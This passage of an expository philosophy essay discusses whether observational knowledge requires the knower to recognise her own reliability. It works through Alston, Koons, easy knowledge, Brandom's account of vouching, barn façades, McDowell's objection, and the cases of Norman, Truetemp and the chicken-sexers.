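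Alston first distinguishes what a belief needs in order to exist from what makes it knowledge. Perhaps nobody can believe that she is tired without knowing something about how tired people behave, because otherwise she would lack the concept. It doesn't follow that this background knowledge is what makes her belief knowledge. Alston compares it to the vocal cords a person needs to make a spoken request, which are not part of what justifies the request.

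Alston's distinction applies to the necktie shop. Sellars may be right that John can't have the concept of green unless he knows which light is good for seeing colours. If so, John needs to know about the light in order to *think* that a tie is green. Whether knowing about the light also helps to make his thought knowledge is a separate question, and one could accept everything Sellars says about whole batteries of concepts and still answer no.

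Alston also points out that a belief can have more than one sufficient support. An adult who sees a tree can usually offer a reason if asked, such as that it looks like a tree, but this does not show that she needs the reason. So the fact that most adults could say something in favour of their own eyesight is not evidence for the recognition condition.

Alston then turns to what he calls the Level Ascent argument, which he finds in both Sellars and the American philosopher Laurence BonJour. Its proponents claim that any supposedly immediate knowledge really depends on a higher-level belief about the first belief's credentials, such as that beliefs of this kind are usually true. Alston complains that Sellars, in the 1956 essay, "just lays it down" that the speaker must recognise her report's authority. He looks for support in the 1971 lecture and finds Sellars treating having good reasons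 as part of what "justified" means. That is too close to the disputed claim to settle the matter, because defenders of immediate knowledge deny that every justified belief needs reasons.

Alston suspects that Sellars found the requirement natural because he confused the activity of justifying a belief with the state of being justified in holding it. The question "What does it take to justify this belief?" can be about either. Nobody thinks a person must actually have argued for all her beliefs, but someone who confuses the two will readily suppose that she must at least be able to. Alston also offers a more charitable explanation, that Sellars may have been thinking only of critically reflective people, who ask what justifies their beliefs and can answer. If only they have knowledge, the requirement follows. But hardly anyone is this reflective about all her beliefs, and if we reserve the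 word "knowledge" for the reflective, we will need another word for what everyone else gets by looking around.

BonJour's version is more explicit. Let F be whatever feature is supposed to justify a belief without help from others:

(i) This belief has feature F.
(ii) Beliefs with feature F are highly likely to be true.
So this belief is highly likely to be true.

BonJour says that for the belief to be justified, the believer must herself be justified in accepting (i) and (ii), so the belief depends on other beliefs after all. Alston grants that (i) and (ii) must be true, but sees no reason why the believer must have any view about them.

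BonJour's reason is that it is irresponsible to hold a belief without grounds for thinking it true. Alston answers that we can't in general choose what to believe. When he seems to see a truck coming down the street, he wouldn't know how to begin to refrain from believing that one is coming. He adds that even if we had duties about belief, a person might meet them by forming perceptual beliefs only when conditions are in fact normal, whether or not she had reasons for thinking they were. And we don't apply duties to dogs or very small children, though he thinks they know plenty.

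Alston is right that the 1956 essay does not support its crucial step, but he sets aside the 1971 lecture a little too quickly as a restatement. Sellars's proposal about guarantees is a claim about how people use the word "know", so we can test it on examples. The example of the four-year-old counts against it, much as the toddler and the biscuits did. Alston also says that he is not arguing that immediate knowledge exists, only that these arguments fail to exclude it. Someone who has never found the examples of the dog or the four-year-old convincing could accept all his criticisms and wait for a better argument.

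### Koons's dilemma

Koons (2015), in *A Fatal Dilemma for Direct Realist Foundationalism*, tries to supply one. He argues against philosophers, such as Alston, who hold that perceptual experience by itself can justify beliefs about the things around us. Reliabilism is not his target, but if he is right, perception alone cannot justify any observation belief.

Koons imagines a man, also called Jones, who knows nothing about viewing conditions and announces "Lo! A black object!" whenever something looks black to him. At night, many things look black but are not. Koons concludes that Jones is never justified in calling a thing black, even when it is. To make justified judgments about colour, a person must understand shadow, reflection, blurring and much else that alters how things look. Koons insists that he is not making the mistake Alston warned against, because his claim is about what it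 takes to *apply* the concept of black by looking, not what it takes to *have* it.

A reliabilist can agree about Jones, because Jones spends a good part of each day in poor light getting colours wrong, and so is unreliable. To tell the two views apart, we need to put him somewhere evenly lit, like John's shop before the electricity, where things that look black nearly always are. Koons would presumably still deny that Jones is justified, since he says such a man is right only by accident, but in the evenly lit shop it is not an accident that Jones is right.

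Even without moving Jones, one could object to Koons that people may adjust for shadows automatically, at a level where there are no beliefs to justify. Koons responds with a dilemma about whether a complex observation, such as "There is a policeman," rests on simpler justified beliefs, such as that a blue shape is ahead.

If reliability is enough for justification, automatic processing can produce justified beliefs about colour and shape. Koons sees no principled reason to deny that it also produces justified beliefs about shadow and blur, since we see those just as we see colours. Beliefs about colour will then depend on justified beliefs about shadow.

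Suppose instead that beliefs about policemen are as basic as any we have. They would still depend on theories. During a thunderstorm, a man who has read some science sees a glow on a steeple and judges at once that it is St Elmo's fire, an electrical effect. A man who has read a lot of supermarket tabloids judges just as quickly that it is a ghost. Only the first belief is justified, and Koons thinks the difference lies in the theories behind them.

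The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Koons argues formally that the ability to make justified judgments about colour requires the ability to make them about shadow and the rest. Alston could accept this. Perhaps nobody learns to tell colours without also learning to notice shadows. Even so, when a woman sees a skein in plain daylight, her eyes may be what make her belief about its colour knowledge, and not her views about shadows. Koons needs the beliefs about shadow to *support* the belief about colour, but his formal argument shows only that anyone who can make justified judgments about colour can also make them about shadow.

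His second half leads to a case that does trouble some reliabilists. A man who has never been able to taste gains the sense through an operation. Without investigating, he decides that sweetness means fat, saltiness means sugar, bitterness means milk and sourness means acid. He is right about sourness, by luck, and from then on, whenever he tastes a lemon, he immediately and correctly believes that it is acidic. Koons says that these beliefs are not justified, which seems right. Armstrong's definition looks too generous here, since a sour taste is a good natural sign of acid. Goldman's account does better because it also considers how the man came to link sourness with acid. He guessed, and guessing is an unreliable process that gave him the wrong answer for the other three tastes.

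A reliabilist like Goldman can accept Koons's point that background theories must be in good order, and can explain that good order by how people came to hold the theories. She would have to give up the idea that observation beliefs stand entirely on their own. But she could still reject the recognition condition, because Koons leaves open whether people must be able to defend their background theories or even have evidence for them.

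### Ten skeins and no foreman

Another objection to reliabilism is the problem of easy knowledge. Suppose the woman in the mill has never had her judgments checked and decides to find out how accurate they are. She works in daylight and is in fact reliable. She picks up a skein, looks at it, and says "green".

1. The skein is green. By the reliabilist's account she knows this, since a reliable process led her to believe it and it is true.
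2. She said "green". She knows this too, because she heard herself.
3. So she was right about that skein.

She does the same with nine more, finds that she was right ten times out of ten, and concludes that she is reliable about the colours of yarn. But she marked each report correct using the judgment she was supposed to be testing, without looking at a colour chart or asking anyone.

To see how bad the method is, put her under a lamp that makes blue yarn look green to her. She goes through ten skeins again, and this time the foreman marks her calls as well:

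| Skeins | She says | Her own marking | The foreman's marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 green | "green" | 4 right | 4 right |
| 3 blue | "green" | 3 right | 3 wrong |
| 3 red | "red" | 3 right | 3 right |
| All ten | | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

She would have given herself full marks whatever the lamp did, so her perfect score should not change how reliable she thinks she is. A perfect score from the foreman would be evidence, because it depends on how well she judges. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten skeins right in a row (0.95 to the tenth power), while someone who is right 70 per cent of the time has about a 3 per cent chance. The foreman is therefore about twenty-one times as likely to give her a perfect score if she is the better judge. If she began by thinking the two levels of reliability equally likely, she could then be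 about 95 per cent sure that she has the higher one.

However, Goldman's two principles seem to imply that her reasoning in the daylight case justifies her conclusion. Each belief about a skein comes from a reliable process, and the induction is conditionally reliable because most people who really have called ten skeins correctly are good at identifying colours. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity*, notes that philosophers have often raised this objection to process reliabilism, and that some of them reject the theory because of it.

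Counting one's own unchecked reports as evidence of one's reliability can be a reliable process, even though it gives everyone the same answer. The method always concludes that the person using it is reliable, so it is right as often as its users are reliable. If nine people in ten see colours normally, it will be right nine times in ten. But it cannot distinguish good judges from bad ones, even when most of its results are true.

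A reliabilist can accept the conclusion and explain why it seems odd. On this view, the woman does come to know that she is reliable, provided that she is, but she can't use this knowledge to settle a doubt. Anyone who doubts her eyesight, including the woman herself, will equally doubt every line of the tally. This fits Alston's distinction between being justified and being able to show it. The view is consistent, but it implies that she learned something about her eyesight from an exercise that could not have given an unfavorable result, and few people will want to accept that.

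A different answer is to add a condition to reliability. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. If the skein had been red, she would not have believed it was green, so she can know that it is green. But if she had been wrong about the skein, she would still have believed she was right, so she can't know in this way that she was right. To know that, she needs the foreman, or at least a test she could fail. It seems correct that she can know colours without a check but needs one to know her own reliability.

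This answer gives up closure, the principle that we know whatever we competently deduce from things we know. She knows that the skein is green and that she called it green, but on this answer she doesn't know that she called it correctly, even though that follows at once. In *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, Melchior presents the choice as a trilemma. If a source can give us knowledge before we know anything about its reliability, we must either allow easy knowledge of its reliability or give up closure. If no source can, we plausibly end in scepticism. Giving up closure for this odd sort of deduction looks the least bad of the three, but it is a real drawback, since we rely on deduction everywhere else.

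The difficulty arises for anyone, reliabilist or not, who thinks that experience can give us knowledge before we know that the experience is trustworthy. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, criticises the usual focus on knowing that one's faculties are reliable, and argues that the real issue is which beliefs must come first in the order of justification. Sellars faces a version of the problem too, because if his Jones knows the colours of past things only from having looked, his evidence amounts to the woman's tally, written down from memory.

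Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, compares two ways of dealing with this. In Ernest Sosa's, a person first gathers a large stock of what he calls animal knowledge by perceiving things reliably. She then deduces from it that her perception is reliable, and her knowledge becomes reflective. The four-year-old has animal knowledge, so Sosa can agree with her parents while still ranking Sellars's reflective knower higher. But the step from animal to reflective knowledge looks very much like counting ten skeins, with a much longer list.

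Steup denies that either kind of knowledge comes first. In his view, a person can't know things by perception at a given time without knowing at that time that her perception is reliable, and she can't know that it is reliable without knowing things by perception. He thinks this circle is harmless because the two kinds of knowledge support each other, like two cards leaning together, and neither has to exist before the other. The woman therefore can't use her tally to learn that she is reliable, since she would already have to know that in order to know the colour of the first skein. The four-year-old has never considered how reliable she is, so on this view she still doesn't know the colour of the cup, unless we credit her with knowing that she is reliable without having thought about it.

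## The view that others can vouch for the speaker

Robert Brandom holds that a speaker who understands her report can know that it is true without being able to vouch for it, if someone else can vouch for it instead. He builds his account of knowledge around people in the position of the four-year-old's father. Sellars and the reliabilists disagree about whether the girl knows the colour of the cup. Her father, in the next room, has noticed that she gets colours right, so he can rely on what she tells him, even though she couldn't tell him why he should.

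### The pottery expert

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom imagines an expert on classical Central American pottery who has learned over the years to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking. She is usually right, but she can't point to any feature that distinguishes them. She looks closely at a piece and finds herself believing that it is Toltec. She distrusts these beliefs, so before she reports anything she checks the fragment with a microscope and chemical analysis. Her colleagues, who have followed her work for years, have noticed that her first impressions are reliable. When the tests confirm that a piece is Toltec, they say she already knew it was.

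Brandom thinks they are right. To count as knowledge, a true belief has to be more than a lucky guess. Good reasons can make it more than that, and so can a well-trained eye, since anyone familiar with the expert's record could have predicted that she would be right.

The example depends on her distrust of her own eye. If she thought she was reliable, she could cite her own reliability as a reason, and an internalist could say that she knows because she has this justification. So Brandom needs someone who is reliable, does not think she is, and forms the belief anyway. (He also discusses chicken-sexers and an imaginary form of blindsight.)

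Such a person sounds confused. If she trusts her eye so little, it is unclear why she believes that the fragment is Toltec, rather than merely noticing that she is inclined to say so. Brandom grants that her belief is irresponsible, but he says that irresponsible beliefs, such as faith, are still beliefs. An internalist who denies that she has a belief because she has no reason for it is assuming what he needs to prove. This is a fair reply to that internalist, but she also won't publish her first impression or stake her reputation on it, which makes it look more like a hunch than a belief. She would have to be sure enough to believe it but not sure enough to rely on it. People are sometimes in this state, as when someone is convinced that she locked the front door but goes back to check.

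The verdict that she already knew has a strange consequence. Suppose a colleague hears her mutter "Toltec" over a fragment, concludes that it is Toltec, and tells her so. When she asks how he knows, he has to answer that she said so. On Brandom's view, she already knew what the fragment was and has learned from him that her own word was good enough. On Sellars's later proposal, that knowing something means having reasons good enough to support a guarantee, she did not know it until he told her.

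Brandom supports his verdict by arguing that we should care about knowledge as well as truth because we want to rely on what other people tell us, and it isn't wise to rely on lucky guesses. This explains why the colleagues should care about the expert's reliability and not about whether she can defend her claims. But she also has to decide what to do, and she can't sensibly act on a belief she has no reason to trust. Whether she counts as knowing seems to depend partly on whether we are asking if others can rely on her belief or if she can.

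### What it takes to call someone a knower

To explain what knowledge is, Brandom asks what a person is doing when she says that someone else knows something. The traditional formula requires a belief that is justified and true. For each part of the formula, he describes something that the person attributing knowledge does. When a colleague says that the expert knows the fragment is Toltec:

1. He attributes a *commitment* to her. He treats her as having claimed that the fragment is Toltec, and so as bound to accept what follows from this, such as that it isn't Aztec.
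2. He attributes an *entitlement* to that commitment. He treats her as having a right to the claim, whether or not she can give reasons for it. (Burge used the same word more narrowly, for warrant without reasons.)
3. He undertakes the same commitment himself, by claiming that the fragment is Toltec.

The third step replaces the truth condition. Brandom thinks that when we call someone's belief true, we are agreeing with it rather than describing a special property it has. In his 1995 reply to McDowell, he gives an example in which someone can take the first two steps but not the third. You are in a darkened room and seem to see a candle ten feet away. I know, but you don't, that there is a mirror halfway to that spot and nothing behind it. I can attribute to you the belief that a candle is there and grant that you are entitled to it, but I can't endorse it, so I can't say that you know it.

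The colleagues' view of the expert's record matters at the second step. If they take her to be reliable, they accept the inference from "She believes, on looking at it, that this is Toltec" to "This is probably Toltec". Sellars required the speaker herself to be able to draw this reliability inference. Brandom calls that requirement "excessive" and applies it only to the person who attributes knowledge to her. Calling a reliable speaker a knower therefore still involves reasons, but they can be the attributor's rather than the speaker's.

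In the example, her colleagues have already noticed her record, but she might have worked alone, with nobody ever comparing her first impressions with the test results. In *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, Čukljević (2021) distinguishes a reading of Brandom on which somebody must actually take the speaker to be reliable from one on which it is enough that somebody could. The first reading implies that the solitary expert would come to know what a fragment was on the day a colleague went through her notebooks, although nothing about her or the fragment had changed. That is hard to believe, and Čukljević prefers the second reading, which he thinks fits Brandom's own writing better.

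The second reading is more plausible, but it brings Brandom very close to reliabilism. If a speaker is reliable, somebody could in principle find this out and vouch for her. Brandom and Goldman would therefore agree about the solitary expert, and about the woman in the mill before the foreman checked her. They would still disagree about why these people know. Brandom thinks that commitments and entitlements exist only because people treat one another as having them, so nobody could know anything unless some people actually assessed one another's claims. But a particular claim can count as knowledge without anyone having assessed it.

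### A community without reasons

Brandom thinks that in isolated cases a person can know something without having reasons for it, but that a whole community could not know everything in this way.

He first describes a community in which people form beliefs only when they think they can justify them. Its children learn to sort lollipops into piles labelled with colour words. They form beliefs like "That lollipop is purple" only after the adults have certified that they sort reliably. If someone asks a child for her reason, she can say that she can tell what is purple by looking. This account is coherent. The children also have better evidence than the woman who marked her own ten skeins, because they could have failed the adults' test.

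In the opposite case, the members of a community usually form true beliefs, by reliable means, but can never give reasons for any of them. None of them can take herself or anyone else to be reliable, because that would give her a reason for a belief. If I think you are reliable about rain and you say that it is raining, for example, I have a reason to believe that it is. So they don't have the idea of a reliable or unreliable source, and they never draw any conclusion from what another member says. Brandom concludes that they are reliable indicators that nobody relies on, and he thinks this is a good reason to deny that they know anything.

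He admits that this argument is not conclusive. It may show that nobody in the community could *say* that anyone knew anything, but it doesn't follow that nobody knew anything. Alston would probably see this as another confusion of levels.

Brandom's stronger argument is about belief. Iron reliably rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, and a land mine reliably explodes when enough weight presses on it, but like the parrot, neither has beliefs. He argues that a response counts as a belief only if the responder can use its content as a premise and as a conclusion. Someone who believes that a ball is red must be able to infer that it is coloured, rule out its being green, and accept its being scarlet as a reason for thinking it red. A community that never treated anything as a reason for anything else would therefore have no beliefs, and so no knowledge, since knowing something requires believing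 it. A reliabilist may reject this account of belief, but she will need another way to distinguish beliefs from reliable responses such as rusting. Whether language models meet the requirement is a separate question.

This argument excludes a community in which nobody has reasons for anything, but it does not obviously exclude one in which people reason from one claim to another and never consider how far to trust anyone's eyesight. These people could infer from smoke in the kitchen that the house is on fire, and they would have beliefs because they could use them in inferences. But if someone asked how they knew there was smoke, they would have no answer. All their observation reports might be knowledge, even though none would meet the recognition condition. To exclude this community too, Brandom would have to show that people can't reason at all without sometimes assessing one another's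 reliability. He may believe this, since he regards learning from others as one of the main purposes of making claims, but it doesn't follow from what he says about rust and land mines.

### How common such speakers are

Brandom calls examples of the expert's kind of knowledge "essentially fringe phenomena" because such knowledge depends on a wider practice of giving reasons. Karyn Freedman (2008), in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom’s Oversight*, agrees that nobody could be in the expert's position about all her beliefs, but denies that such cases are rare. Her examples are survivors of sexual violence. After an assault, a woman may be convinced that a certain man is dangerous, or that the world is less safe than she had thought, and may be right without being able to defend her belief. In one example, a woman won't stay alone in a room with her father. She is sure she would be in danger,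 but she can't explain why.

Freedman gives two reasons why survivors often can't defend such beliefs. First, they may have trouble remembering what happened. Theories of trauma disagree about whether the memory is lost for good or only cut off from ordinary recall, and Freedman favours the latter view. Second, even survivors who remember live in a society that plays down how common such violence is, so they come to doubt their own judgement. She cites Canadian figures from the 1990s, according to which 51 per cent of women had experienced physical or sexual violence since the age of sixteen, and concludes that knowledge without reasons is "run of the mill".

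Freedman's examples are not equally strong. Some of the beliefs are general, such as that strangers cannot be trusted. Freedman treats statistics about violence as evidence that survivors formed these beliefs reliably, but the statistics bear only on whether the beliefs are true. A reliable way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones, and a single terrible experience might convince a person that strangers are dangerous even if she lived somewhere very safe. The belief about the father is a better example, because his own conduct presumably led to it. It does assume that an event can shape someone's beliefs when she can't recall it, and psychologists still dispute how often this happens with traumatic events.

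Still, Freedman seems right that Brandom goes too far in treating these cases as oddities. Brandom's argument shows that knowledge without reasons depends on other people giving and asking for reasons, but such knowledge could still be very common. Loans are common, although no economy could exist in which everyone only borrowed. Albert's history quiz is a less painful example of knowledge without reasons, if Radford was right about it.

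The survivors' cases also help to decide who must do the vouching. The people best placed to vouch for the woman who fears her father may be relatives who insist that nothing happened. If knowledge required someone to actually vouch for her, they could take away her knowledge by refusing. On the reading Čukljević prefers, it is enough that someone could recognise her reliability, so their refusal does not change what she knows, though it greatly affects whether anyone listens to her.

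### Barn façades

Anyone who vouches for a speaker also has to consider where she is speaking. Alvin Goldman showed this in 1976 with an example that Brandom develops further. A man with normal eyesight looks at a red barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that the county has 999 barn façades that nobody can tell from real barns by looking. It has only one real barn, and he happens to be looking at it.

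Goldman and Brandom both think the man does not know that it is a barn, because he is right only by luck. His reasons are as good as those of anyone looking at a barn, and the barn causes his belief in the usual way, so truth, good reasons and the right causal connection are not enough for knowledge. Goldman's explanation was that he is not reliable about barns *in this county*.

Brandom then asks why we should count only this county. Suppose that it is one of a hundred in its state, and that the others have only real barns. The state is one of fifty in the country, and the other states are as full of façades as the county is. Outside the country, hardly anyone builds façades. Brandom gives no figures for these larger regions, but we can make some up. Let each county have 1,000 things that look like barns, let every state have a hundred counties, and let the world have two hundred countries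 of this size, all but one of them free of façades. The man calls everything that looks like a barn a barn, so his reports are right as often as such things are barns:

| Cases counted | Things that look like barns | Real barns | Share of his reports that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one look | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The county | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The state | 100,000 | 99,001 | 99% |
| The country | 5,000,000 | 103,901 | 2% |
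| The world | 1,000,000,000 | 995,103,901 | 99.5% |

The *reference class* is the set of cases over which we count a speaker's successes. The man belongs to all five classes at once, and he is reliable in three and very unreliable in the other two. Brandom says that no fact about the world makes one of these classes the right one. If he is right, reliabilists cannot use purely natural-scientific terms to explain what makes a true belief knowledge, as many of them hoped to, because someone still has to choose the class. The case of the woman in the mill raised the same problem on a smaller scale, when a change of stock lowered the chance that "green" was right from 95 to 16 per cent.

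One possible reply for reliabilists is to stop judging reliability by counting barns inside a boundary. As Freedman describes Goldman's 1976 condition, a reliable process must produce true beliefs in relevant situations that did not arise, as well as in actual ones. A man driving around the county could easily have stopped in front of a façade, but he could not so easily have been on another continent. Which situations are relevant therefore depends on facts about him and his route. Brandom could ask how easily a situation must have been able to arise for it to count. A reliabilist has no exact answer, but "know" may be vague in just this way. That vagueness seems better than letting the verdict depend on where the county ends.

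Another reply is that the purposes of the person asking determine the reference class. A farmer who wants to know whether to store hay in this building, for example, has reason to consider the façades nearby. But this reply accepts Brandom's point that nature does not determine the class. It preserves only the claim that there is a fact about the man's reliability once somebody has chosen a class.

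Reliabilists can also point out that their opponents face the same problem. An internalist who says that looking like a barn is good evidence of being a barn must mean that it is good evidence among some range of things. This is true, but it leaves both sides with the problem. Brandom himself accepts that cases in which the verdict keeps changing are exceptional. The father who sees the glowing stove ring is reliable about it on any sensible way of counting.

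Brandom solves this by treating the choice of region as an extra premise in the attributor's inference. She can safely conclude that a barn is there from the man's report and the premise that he is in this state, but not from his report and the premise that he is in this county. Both premises are true, but there is no contradiction because the inferences are different, and outside mathematics a good inference often stops being good when we learn more.

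This explains how two people can reach different verdicts about the man without either being mistaken about the facts, but it doesn't tell someone who knows both premises how to judge him. The usual advice is to use the most specific information one has, so she should count the county rather than the state. But on Brandom's account, anyone who says that the man knows has already endorsed the claim that this building is a barn. If she also uses that claim as a premise, the inference from his report can't fail, and she is back in the first row of the table. So she must leave out some of what she knows when she judges his entitlement, and Brandom gives no rule for what to leave out. He might reply that he didn't set out to give one, since he was arguing only that nature does not supply it.

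Vouching therefore has the same weakness as a speaker's trust in herself. The pottery expert's colleagues know how well she has done on the kinds of fragments they have seen tested. If the next crate comes from a site where nearly everything is Aztec, more of her "Toltec" verdicts will be wrong, and her colleagues may be as slow to notice as she is.

### McDowell's objection

John McDowell's "Knowledge and the Internal" (1995) denies that anyone else can complete a person's standing as a knower. According to the course notes *McDowell and reason externalism*, his main target is a hybrid view of knowledge. On this view, a person can ensure through her own careful thinking that her belief is justified, whatever the world is like, and the world then determines whether the belief is also true.

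McDowell has two objections. The first is that we value good reasoning because it makes us likely to be right, and whether a method does so depends on the world. If reason is restricted to what a person can secure without help from the world, she can't use it to establish that her methods are reliable. *McDowell and reason externalism* points out that this objection does not affect ordinary reliabilists, who don't require the knower to assess her methods. McDowell instead rejects their view because it leaves no principled way to deny knowledge to a thermometer.

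John's neckties illustrate the second objection. John looks at a green tie in daylight, and a twin of his looks at a blue tie under a lamp that makes it look green. Neither has any reason to be suspicious. On the hybrid view, they are equally justified in believing that their ties are green, and John knows that his is green only because his belief is also true. The truth of his belief then seems to be luck that has nothing to do with his reasons, but knowledge is supposed to be more than a belief that happens to be true.

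McDowell concludes that John had a better reason than his twin. John *sees that* his tie is green, and nobody can see that a tie is green unless it is, so his reason rules out his being wrong. His twin only seems to see that his own tie is green, and he can't tell that this is a worse reason. John needed some luck to be in this position, but once he is in it he needs no more luck in order to know.

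Brandom replied in the same year that McDowell was right about the hybrid view but had left out other people. McDowell says that *we* should not expect to get into a perfect position by our own efforts, and Brandom points out that "we" could mean each of us alone or all of us together. He thinks the underlying mistake is to look for everything knowledge requires inside one person's reasons. Truth and reliability may lie outside John's reasons and still be matters of reasons, because another person brings them in by endorsing his claim and accepting the inference from his word. Brandom adds that he is not giving the community the last word, since a whole community can be wrong and another person can say so.

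McDowell did not accept this as a friendly addition. He replied that Brandom had assumed that no justification could rule out a belief's being false, which McDowell had argued against. He also counted Brandom's account among those his argument was meant to refute. This is understandable, since on that account John's own reasons leave open whether the tie is green, and someone else then adds that it is.

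Brandom has a partial answer to this. The attributor agrees with John and also treats his word as a good guide to the colour of ties in this light. She would not treat the twin's word that way if she knew about the twin's lamp. So the truth of John's belief is not quite an accident relative to his entitlement. But good guides are sometimes wrong, so someone can be entitled to a claim that is false. McDowell thinks that seeing rules this out, while Brandom thinks that nothing does and that knowledge doesn't require ruling it out.

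They disagree most sharply about people like the pottery expert. According to Čukljević, McDowell objects that such people are not aware of anything in their experience on which they base their reports, so their words are blind reactions rather than rational responses to what they see. On this view, the expert sees the fragment but presumably does not see *that* it is Toltec.

McDowell also argues that what Brandom calls observational knowledge is really inferential, because we have to use the reliability inference to show that a reliable speaker knows something. Brandom had made much the same charge against Sellars. According to Čukljević, Brandom replied that how a person came by a belief matters to its justification, and that the remaining disagreement was mostly about words. Čukljević finds this too conciliatory. It seems to matter who makes the inference. The expert's colleagues infer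 from her verdict that the fragment is Toltec, while she only looks at it. McDowell's charge succeeds only if an inference that other people use to show that she knows is thereby part of *how* she knows, and it isn't clear why that should be so.

The essay *Neither/Nor* denies that knowledge needs the kind of supporting reason McDowell describes, and argues that whether a belief is justified depends on whether it is knowledge, not on how well the thinker's reasons support it. Čukljević thinks that the barn façades are also a serious problem for McDowell. The man in the county has a real barn in plain view, so if seeing it makes the fact available to him, he should know that it is a barn. McDowell could say that the man does not see *that* it is a barn, because in this county he can't tell barns from façades. But then the man's unreliability explains why he doesn't know, and it is hard to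 say what his experience adds. If McDowell says instead that the man does know, he has to accept that the man can tell by sight that this is a barn, although he would be wrong about everything else in the county that he called a barn.

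## Test cases of reliable speakers who do not know they are reliable

The pottery expert is reliable about Toltec fragments but doesn't know it. Philosophers have invented several other people like this to test their theories. Two of these cases, a clairvoyant named Norman and a man named Truetemp, have become standard objections to reliabilism. Psychologists have also studied real people who seem to be in a similar position.

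### Norman, Truetemp and Albert

In 1980, Laurence BonJour introduced the case of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence about that either. De Brasi (2015) notes in *Reliability and social knowledge-relevant responsibility* that BonJour designed the case so that nothing else Norman believes counts against this belief.

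BonJour thinks Norman does not know where the President is. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no grounds for believing that. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to dismiss his belief about it as a hunch. Either way, BonJour thinks it is irrational of Norman to keep his belief about where the President is.

*Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel 2012) discusses Norman alongside Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has implanted a device in Truetemp's head without his knowledge. It measures the temperature at his scalp, makes him think of that temperature, and causes him to accept the thought without reflection. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer wrote in 1990 that Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

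Albert, whom Radford called Jean, is a more ordinary character. He gives the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death in the history quiz but thinks he is guessing, so he misjudges his own reliability.

All three men give true answers from a reliable source, and none of them can vouch for his answer. The cases differ in other ways, and the views imply different verdicts:

| | Norman | Truetemp | Albert |
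|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Clairvoyance | A device in his head | A forgotten lesson |
| Does he believe it? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| His view of his own accuracy | None he has grounds for | He has never looked into it | He thinks he is guessing |
| Who could vouch for him | Anyone who tested him | The surgeon | Whoever marks the quiz |
| Sellars | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
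| Simple reliabilism | Knows | Knows | Knows, if he believes it |
| Brandom | Knows, if it is enough that somebody could vouch for him | Knows | Knows, if he believes it |

Albert is a poor test of the recognition condition because he doesn't know that he is reliable and may not believe the date he gives either. A reader who denies that Albert knows the date could be responding to either fact. Truetemp believes the temperature he reports, but Lehrer's story includes a surgeon who could vouch for him, and readers may or may not take the surgeon into account. Norman's case has neither complication, but he is clairvoyant, and most readers think clairvoyance is nonsense.

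A reliabilist might say that readers can't put aside their disbelief in clairvoyance just because a story requires it. De Brasi tests this reply with the case of Norm, who grew up in a community that relies on clairvoyance. Some of its members have evidence that the power is reliable, but she has never thought about it and has none herself. She too comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. De Brasi thinks that Norm knows this and Norman doesn't, and that disbelief in clairvoyance can't explain the difference, since it should affect both verdicts equally. If he is right, it matters whether other people actually endorse the speaker's way of forming beliefs, and not only whether they could. But Norm grew up among people who acted on their clairvoyance, and she presumably saw it work, so it is hard to imagine her having no evidence of its reliability, as De Brasi stipulates.

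### Chicken-sexers and blindsight

Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, because males eat expensive feed and lay no eggs. Experts can do this quickly and very accurately but, according to folklore, have no idea how. Brandom repeats a version he had heard, in which the experts think they are using their eyes but research has shown that they are using smell. Philosophers often add that the chicken-sexer doesn't realise he is accurate. De Brasi reports that philosophers disagree about whether such a person knows the sex of a chick.

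The research doesn't support either part of the story. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals and observed a man named Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in fifty years. The sexer opens the chick's vent under a bright lamp and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump that the trade calls the bead. The bead is usually convex in males and is flat or concave in females.

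To find out how much of the skill this difference explains, Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures of chicks' genitals, many of them rare and difficult types, to students and academics who knew nothing about the subject. These beginners sexed 60.5 per cent correctly. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shapes to look for, and their score rose to 84 per cent. The professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. Beginners who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time. After reading the sheet, beginners also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

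The study does not mention smell, which could not have helped with the pictures. Professionals are right more than 98 per cent of the time at work and did much worse on the pictures. That gap could suggest that smell helps with live chicks, but about half of it disappears once the scores are adjusted for how rare the pictured types are. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest comes from the pictures themselves, since a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead and watch it change shape.

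The professionals also knew well how accurate they were. They trained on live birds while experts checked their work, and estimated that they had taken about two and a half months on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy. Learning all the rare types took years. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for every chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for every mistake, so anyone below about 97 per cent accuracy would have owed it money. At 98 per cent, a sexer would have earned $2.80 for a thousand chicks, and at 99.4 per cent, the professionals' average best, $7.84.

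Expert chicken-sexers may be unable to explain some of their verdicts, as the folklore says. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, says they often claim to have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats a story from his paper about a sexer who saw "nothing there" but knew the chick was a cockerel. But a professional knows how accurate he is, like the woman in the mill after the foreman has checked her, so Sellars can agree that he knows which chicks are male. A trainee who has become accurate but hasn't yet heard her results would be a better test.

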